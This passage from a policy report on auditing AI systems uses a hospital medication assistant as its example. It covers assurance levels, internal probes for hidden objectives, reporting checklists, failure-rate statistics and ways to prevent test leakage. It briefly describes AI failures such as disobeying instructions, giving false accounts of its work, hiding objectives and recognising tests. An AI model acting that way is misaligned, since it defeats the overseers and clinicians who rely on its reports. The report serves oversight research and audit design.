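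The ratings depend heavily on judgement. California's SB 53 is rated red, while the EU's duties for the most capable models and the instruments from Canada, South Korea and India are rated amber, although all five have the same access code. The paper's reason for the red rating is that behavioural tests and documents can't prove the absence of a catastrophic risk. That is a reason to doubt the evidence, but the colours are supposed to compare levels of access. The same reasoning would probably make the EU's duties red too, since they also cover loss of control. If the colours compared only access, SB 53 would be amber.

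Seth and Sankarapu's paper also has factual problems. They checked only four of the table's 21 rows against the original legal texts. They write that SB 53 has no civil penalties, but Latham & Watkins list a maximum of $1 million. They count four red rows in the text, but the table has three, apparently because they counted the vetoed bill twice. They rate the United Arab Emirates' strategy amber even though the table gives no access level for it.

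The paper's main finding is that no instrument matches the available access for every claim it covers. The paper shows that this finding holds when the doubtful ratings are changed, but largely because it rests on the argument, discussed earlier, that behaviour can't prove a hidden property absent, so the coding adds little independent support.

Seth and Sankarapu read California's SB 53 as requiring developers to establish that a model has no hidden objectives. But the Illinois law, which follows California's closely, requires a developer to describe its assessments and summarise their results. A developer could comply by reporting honestly that its tests were inconclusive. The larger danger is that readers will take a published summary as proof of safety. Seth and Sankarapu sensibly propose that laws state what each kind of evidence can establish.

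The Illinois law came too late to be included in the inventory. It gives an outside auditor a legal right to internal documents, which closes part of the gap in access. It doesn't guarantee access to a model's activations, which Seth and Sankarapu want for checking claims about hidden objectives.

They hope that by 2028, a developer's submission under the EU act could include a certificate from an outside verifier, based partly on probes of the model's internals. In their proposed pilot, a probe would need an AUROC of at least 0.95. The AgentDecept probe described earlier would meet that threshold and still miss most falsifications when few false alarms are allowed. A minimum detection rate would be a better legal standard.

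### Who sets the threshold

Most of the numbers in these laws determine which companies they cover, how much harm counts as a catastrophe, and how quickly developers must report. The state laws also mention thresholds for models, but each developer sets its own, and these thresholds concern capabilities, such as whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. An alignment threshold would limit how often a model does something its developer or user has forbidden, and a model could pass either kind of test while failing the other.

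Letting developers choose also discourages precise promises. Illinois can fine a large developer for violating its own framework. An auditor can check a promise to keep the failure rate below 1 in 1,000, and the attorney general can enforce it, so that promise carries much more legal risk than a promise to keep failures "appropriately low."

New York's new office could reduce this advantage because, as Alston & Bird note, it can set safety and transparency standards as well as collect reports. It could require every covered developer to report certain failure rates in the same form, even before anyone agrees on what the limits should be.

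For the medication assistant, the hospital still has to rely mainly on medical device rules, its contract and the laws against deceptive advertising. Texas used such a law against Pieces Technologies over its advertised error rates. Advertising law doesn't require the maker to publish a failure rate, but it can punish the maker for advertising one without adequate evidence.

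## Proposals for audit reports in sensitive sectors

No law described so far specifies what an audit of the medication assistant must contain, so the hospital has to write its own terms into the contract. It can borrow from published proposals on how much readers can rely on an audit, what evidence a developer could supply from its model's internals, and what a test report should disclose.

### Four levels of assurance

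Brundage and colleagues use four AI Assurance Levels to grade audits of the companies that build the most capable models. At each higher level, the auditor has more access, spends longer on the audit and accepts fewer of the company's claims without checking them. The dates and costs are their January 2026 estimates, and they call the costs very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible | Cost |
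|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, plus a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | Now | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Some internal signals, samples of logs, unredacted safety cases, staff interviews | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
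| 3. High | Several years | Weights and internals of every model, any record or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Early 2027 at best | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Everything, including unannounced inspections | Very little | Late 2027 at best | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all developers of such models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. A typical level 1 conclusion would be that in three weeks of testing, the auditor found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. In some other fields, such a check wouldn't count as an audit, as they acknowledge. At level 2, the auditor also repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model under examination is the one in use. METR's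 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports fall between the two levels.

The levels describe confidence in a whole company, but the hospital wants to know about one product. The hospital's auditor would look at a single system, as at level 1, but rely on direct evidence, as at level 2. The contract should therefore list what the auditor may examine and what they have to take on trust, instead of just naming a level. The usual names for types of access are also inconsistent. Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 access as black-box even though it includes the probabilities of possible next tokens, which others class as grey-box.

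Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lapse when an underlying assumption fails. The auditor can either keep a current record of the assumptions and downgrade the conclusion when one changes, or give the conclusion a fixed expiry date. How often to check depends on how fast the thing being checked changes. Reviewing a company's decision-making once or twice a year is enough, but a new release or serious incident calls for its own review, and software should monitor the model's behaviour continuously. Brundage and colleagues concede that there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new audit. For the medication assistant, the list of components drawn up earlier settles most of that question.

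Another proposal is to use government purchasing. A public body buying AI for health or defence would first require an audit, specifying its level, the risks it must cover and the accreditation the auditor must hold. A public hospital could put such conditions in its next tender. But purchasing rules affect only companies that want to sell to the government. If the hospital were buying an assistant built on another developer's model, it would also have to address its conditions to both companies, because the assistant's maker can arrange an audit of the product, but only the model's developer can give auditors access to its records.

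### Evidence from inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu propose that laws should state what each kind of evidence can establish. The hospital could adopt this idea at no cost by adding a sentence to its contract. The sentence might say that test results are evidence of the assistant's failure rate in the situations tested, and that the maker may not cite them as proof that the assistant has no hidden aims.

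For claims that tests of behaviour can't support, they propose a voluntary pilot with six contract terms:

- **P1, the claim.** It takes the form "the model reliably does X in context C", and the verifier must be able to check X on private test items.
- **P2, the evidence.** Besides ordinary test results, the developer supplies a probe that recognises from the model's activations when a request calls for X. It also supplies an activation-patching experiment, which alters chosen parts of the model's internal activity to find the parts that X depends on. A third comparison shows that the probe's signal, or the mechanism behind X, appeared during safety training and not before.
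- **P3, the thresholds.** The verifier or another independent body sets minimum results in advance. The probe needs an AUROC of at least 0.95. If X is refusing dangerous requests, disabling the relevant parts must shift the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations. The difference between before and after safety training must be greater than zero.
- **P4, the repetition.** The verifier repeats the work in a secure enclave, using the developer's published code, and logs any departure from it.
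- **P5, the budget.** Both sides fix the amount of computing beforehand, for example one day on a single Nvidia H100 processor.
- **P6, publication.** The verifier publishes the result whether or not it supports the claim.

P6 would be worth copying in any audit, because it removes the kind of veto that Anthropic held over two of METR's reviews. P3 also prevents a developer from negotiating the pass mark down, but one of its minimums, a difference above zero, is too weak. Even if safety training had no effect on the signal, random variation would produce such a difference about half the time. The contract should require a difference larger than chance would explain.

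A bigger problem with P1 is that, as written, the pilot would collect internal evidence mostly about the claims that need it least. Seth and Sankarapu's example of X is refusing to help someone make a biological weapon, which ordinary tests can already measure. Their main concern is whether a model has a hidden objective, and a verifier can't write private test items for an objective nobody has identified.

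The evidence in P2 could still help the hospital's auditor choose better tests. Suppose X is obeying an instruction to hold a drug. If the probe responds to "hold the heparin" but not to "don't give the heparin tonight", the auditor should add sessions with the second wording. But this evidence can't replace any of the test sessions, because none of it produces a failure rate.

Seth and Sankarapu think that probes and small patching experiments are feasible in enclaves for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that full patching is not feasible for models above about 405 billion. The speed tests described earlier, which included a model of 229 billion parameters, suggest that enclaves are becoming less of an obstacle. Access to the model as it was before safety training may be harder to get, because developers guard it from competitors. A maker that rents its model from another company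 probably doesn't have that version either.

### What a test report should disclose

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) offer a checklist for developers who publish tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They wrote it after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover the danger a test addresses, how the testers built and graded it, how they drew out the model's abilities, the results, the comparison with human performance, and the conclusions. A report earns one point for meeting a criterion and half a point for partly meeting it. Some criteria are alternatives, so a model-graded test with a human comparison has to meet 23.

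Many of the criteria address problems described in earlier sections. The developer has to name the exact version tested, give a margin of uncertainty and the number of runs, and state whether anyone compared an automated grader's verdicts with those of people or another grader. It also has to state what result would have changed its conclusion, whether it registered this beforehand, and how long its staff had to interpret the results before release. This must all be in one document, since readers can easily miss details scattered across several. McCaslin and colleagues mention a test that OpenAI changed from multiple-choice to open-ended questions for its o3 model. The change made the test harder, and a reader who didn't know about it would misjudge the score.

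If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can give it to an independent party, such as a government institute. That party then adds a statement about the detail to the report. A hospital could use the same method for patients' records.

STREAM grades only the reporting. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a full account of a badly designed test can earn a top score, so a high score doesn't mean that a model is safe.

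The criteria on graders, versions and uncertainty would suit an alignment test with almost no change, but those on drawing out abilities would not. A weapons test measures the most a model can do, using special prompts and several attempts, because an attacker may need to succeed only once. The medication test has to imitate ordinary work, because the claim is about how often the assistant fails on the wards. The comparison with human experts could become a comparison with doctors' and nurses' error rates. The checklist also lacks items that an alignment test needs, including whether the model recognised the test, how many runs the testers discarded, and when the result expires.

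### The audit file for the medication assistant

The hospital can use these proposals and the evidence from earlier sections to specify what the auditor must hand over. The example below assumes the auditor has finished the test.

If an auditor could be sure of spotting every failure, 2,995 sessions without a failure would be enough to confirm the maker's limit of 1 in 1,000 for each kind of failure. But the pharmacists who read the sessions may miss some failures, so the auditor plans for 4,100 sessions. The hospital hides another 200 among them, 100 with a disobeyed instruction and 100 with a false or incomplete account. The pharmacists find 97 of the disobeyed instructions and 88 of the false or incomplete accounts, and no failures in the real sessions.

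To calculate an upper bound, the auditor splits the 5% error allowance equally between the two sources of uncertainty. At 97.5% confidence, 4,100 clean sessions show that failures the pharmacists would notice occur in fewer than 0.899 in 1,000 sessions. At the same confidence, the hidden sessions show that the pharmacists notice at least 91.5% of disobeyed instructions and 80% of bad accounts. Dividing 0.899 by these shares gives upper bounds of 0.98 in 1,000 for disobedience and 1.12 in 1,000 for misreporting. The auditor can therefore confirm the claim about disobedience but not the one about misreporting, although the pharmacists found no real failure of either kind. The maker can advertise a limit of 1.2 in 1,000 for misreporting or pay for a larger test.

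In the table, "added" marks details that are not in any of the three proposals but follow from the evidence on testing and auditing in earlier sections.

| Item | Entry in the file | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Claim in full | Two counts, each below 1 in 1,000 sessions; adult inpatients on general wards | Form of claim from Seth and Sankarapu; rate, unit and 95% confidence added |
| Test plan | Filed before the first session: 4,100 new sessions, no failures allowed, rules for interrupted sessions | Advance registration from Brundage and colleagues; numbers and rules added |
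| All runs | 4,112 sessions started; a network fault cut off 12, which the pharmacists also read; the maker's own tests of older builds, with 9 failures in 6,000 sessions | Added |
| Grader checks | 97 of 100 and 88 of 100 hidden failures found | Checking of graders from McCaslin and colleagues; hidden failures added |
| Access | Granted: order records, logs, the nurses' screens. Refused: the underlying model's activations | Brundage and colleagues |
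| Fingerprint | Hashes of the model, prompt and filters; versions of connected systems | Matching the tested model to the one in use from Brundage and colleagues; other components added |
| Monitoring plan | Number of confirmed failures at which the hospital acts | Continuous monitoring from Brundage and colleagues; numbers added |
| Change triggers | Any change to a listed component, apart from those approved in advance | Brundage and colleagues; list added |
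| Auditor's interests | Who chose and paid the auditor, other work for the maker, share of income from the maker, shareholdings; fee and hours worked | Brundage and colleagues; fee and hours added |
| Expiry | Six months after the test, or at the first change trigger | Expiry from Brundage and colleagues; six months added |

The maker refused access to the activations because another company owns the underlying model. Brundage and colleagues think an auditor should assume the worst when a company refuses access without an adequate reason. The maker has such a reason, so the auditor can still confirm the count of disobeyed instructions. But the auditor should state on the first page of the file that nobody examined the model's internals and that the conclusion doesn't cover hidden objectives.

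For the monitoring plan, suppose again that the hospital expects 40,000 sessions in six months and that its monitor catches 60% of failures. If the assistant were exactly at the limit for one kind of failure, pharmacists would confirm about 24 cases. With 15 or fewer, the monitoring supports the claim at 95% confidence. With 33 or more, it contradicts the claim at the same confidence, and the hospital should stop the assistant from placing orders. The hospital should also do this if a failure kills a patient, even if there are fewer than 33 cases. Otherwise, a count from 16 to 32 is inconclusive and calls for a new test. These numbers depend on the 60%, so the hospital has to keep measuring it.

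Accountants often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees as a threat to the firm's independence. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors of the largest AI developers may need a higher limit because there are so few of these developers. Hospitals buy from many more companies, so an auditor of medical products could probably stay under 15%. A hospital could also ask its auditor to follow AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and bars payment that depends on the result. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, says that in every assessment it follows principles that build on AEF-1, and it has published some of its reports independently of the developers.

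The claim, change triggers, auditor's interests and expiry date contain nothing confidential, so everyone should get them in full. The other items need different versions for different readers, and Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to confirm that any public summary is fair. This report adds the division below.

| Item | Public | Hospital | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test plan | Number of sessions, pass rule, a few altered examples | Also the types of situation covered | Everything, including the scripts |
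| All runs | Counts of sessions, failures and exclusions | Also the full sessions drawn from its own records | Every session |
| Grader checks | Share of hidden failures found | Also the missed cases | Everything |
| Access | What the maker granted and refused | Also the maker's reasons | Everything, including correspondence |
| Fingerprint | Version name and one overall hash | A hash or version for each component | The same as the hospital |
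| Monitoring plan | Action levels and half-yearly counts | Everything | Everything |

A bank could use the same file for an AI agent that recommends loans. It might leave the types of situation the auditor tested out of the public version, since a fraudster could use them to work out what wasn't tested. A defence ministry might publish only the auditor's name, the level of assurance and the expiry date. The public would then have to trust the ministry's choice of auditor, so someone outside the ministry, such as a parliamentary committee with security clearance, should be able to read the rest.

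### Cost, secrecy and leaked tests

At ten minutes a session, reading all 4,312 sessions takes about 720 hours. If pharmacists cost $100 an hour, that is $72,000 for the reading alone, which is a lot for a start-up. Exempting small companies, as US state laws do with a revenue threshold, would make little sense here because a wrong dose does the same harm whoever sold the software. A small company could instead make a weaker claim. Supporting a limit of 1 in 100 takes 299 clean sessions, or about 50 hours of reading, if the readers miss nothing. The hospital could then have its pharmacists approve every order until the company can afford a stricter test. Several hospitals could also share one audit if each checks its own installation and mix of patients.

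Companies also worry about exposing secrets. Canadian government guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, lists information an evaluator might reasonably withhold, such as safety-critical data, attack methods that would help criminals, and test questions that could end up in training data. The list does not include failure counts, and a company that has advertised its failure rate has little basis for calling the evidence for it a trade secret. The auditor can read more sensitive material on the company's premises or on devices the company controls. If the auditor and the company disagree about what to remove from the public version, Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration.

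Leaks of test items are harder to prevent. The assistant probably runs on the maker's servers, so the maker can see each test session as it happens. The contract can forbid the maker to keep the sessions or train on them. The auditor can also add a "canary", a unique string of characters that would show up in a later model if it had learned from the test, but a dishonest maker could delete the string before training. Drawing new sessions from the hospital's records for every test is safer, because a leaked session would be of little help on later tests. The auditor can then publish examples from old tests, after changing the details that might identify patients.

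### Box-ticking and premature standards

A company can fill in every line of an audit file without making its product safer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* describes a similar problem in developers' safety frameworks, which have become more detailed but sometimes still lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking specific questions, such as whether someone independent reviewed the answer key, as well as how the developer built the test. Specific questions help, but an auditor can still answer them carelessly.

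The hidden failures are a better safeguard because careless work makes the result worse. If the pharmacists skimmed the sessions and found only 50 of 100 hidden failures, the upper bound would rise to about 2.3 in 1,000, and the auditor couldn't confirm the claim. This works only if the auditor doesn't know which sessions are fakes. The safeguard also doesn't cover the descriptive parts of the file, such as the reasons for refusing access, so someone still has to read those critically.

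Another objection is that standards written now will soon be out of date. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that when regulators know little about a new technology, detailed rules often do more harm than good. It wants AI rules to expire unless lawmakers renew them. In a related criticism, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes OpenAI's blueprint for federal law as "a sequence with unstated prerequisites" presented as a list of obligations.

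Brundage and colleagues share the worry about rigid standards and recommend lasting goals with methods that can change. The audit file could follow that advice. It would always have to state how many failures the graders missed, but the hospital wouldn't prescribe a particular grader or probe. A review every two years could drop items that nobody uses, though the arithmetic behind the sample sizes is unlikely to go out of date.

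### Disclosure first, or rules first?

John Bailey argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can keep up. His study, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, covers the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Nobody yet knows what failure rate a good medication assistant can achieve, so a regulator that set a limit today would be guessing. The limit could keep useful products out if it was too strict, or give bad ones official approval if it was too loose. After a few years of comparable audit files, the regulator could base the limit on evidence.

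Mike Sexton of Third Way, another think tank, takes the opposite view. In *Check Before Launch* (2026), he calls for mandatory government vetting of the most capable models before release, and points out that the US has long regulated products that can affect people's health and safety. According to ARI (2026), a US advocacy group, the Trump administration already regularly prevents releases on unspecified grounds. This combines the main drawback of rules, that they can block a product, with the main drawback of secrecy, that neither the developer nor the public can check the decision.

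Whether to start with disclosure depends partly on what people can do with the information. An unaudited failure rate would be a poor basis for a later limit, because the most optimistic companies would appear to have the safest products. For the hospital's assistant, a regulator could therefore require audited figures from the start and leave the limit until later. It should also commit to a date for deciding on the limit, because disclosure rules could stall in the same way as voluntary commitments. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) warns that treating such commitments as a permanent solution could lead to a decade of promises without enforceable accountability.

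Many developers would prefer to decide for themselves when an outside check is needed. The Frontier Model Forum, their association, supports outside assessments "where appropriate". It says that repeating tests takes time and computing power, may require access to company secrets, and won't reproduce a model's answers exactly. OpenAI, one of its members, is less cautious in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, which lists "independent, objective audits" among the core elements that state laws should share.

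The Forum's reasons are more persuasive when a developer is deciding which of hundreds of internal tests an outsider should repeat than when a hospital will rely on a single advertised number to treat patients. A simple rule would require an outside audit of any failure rate a company advertises to a hospital, without requiring companies to state one. Some makers would respond by dropping the number from their brochures. The hospital could prevent that by refusing to buy any assistant that places drug orders unless its failure rate has been audited.
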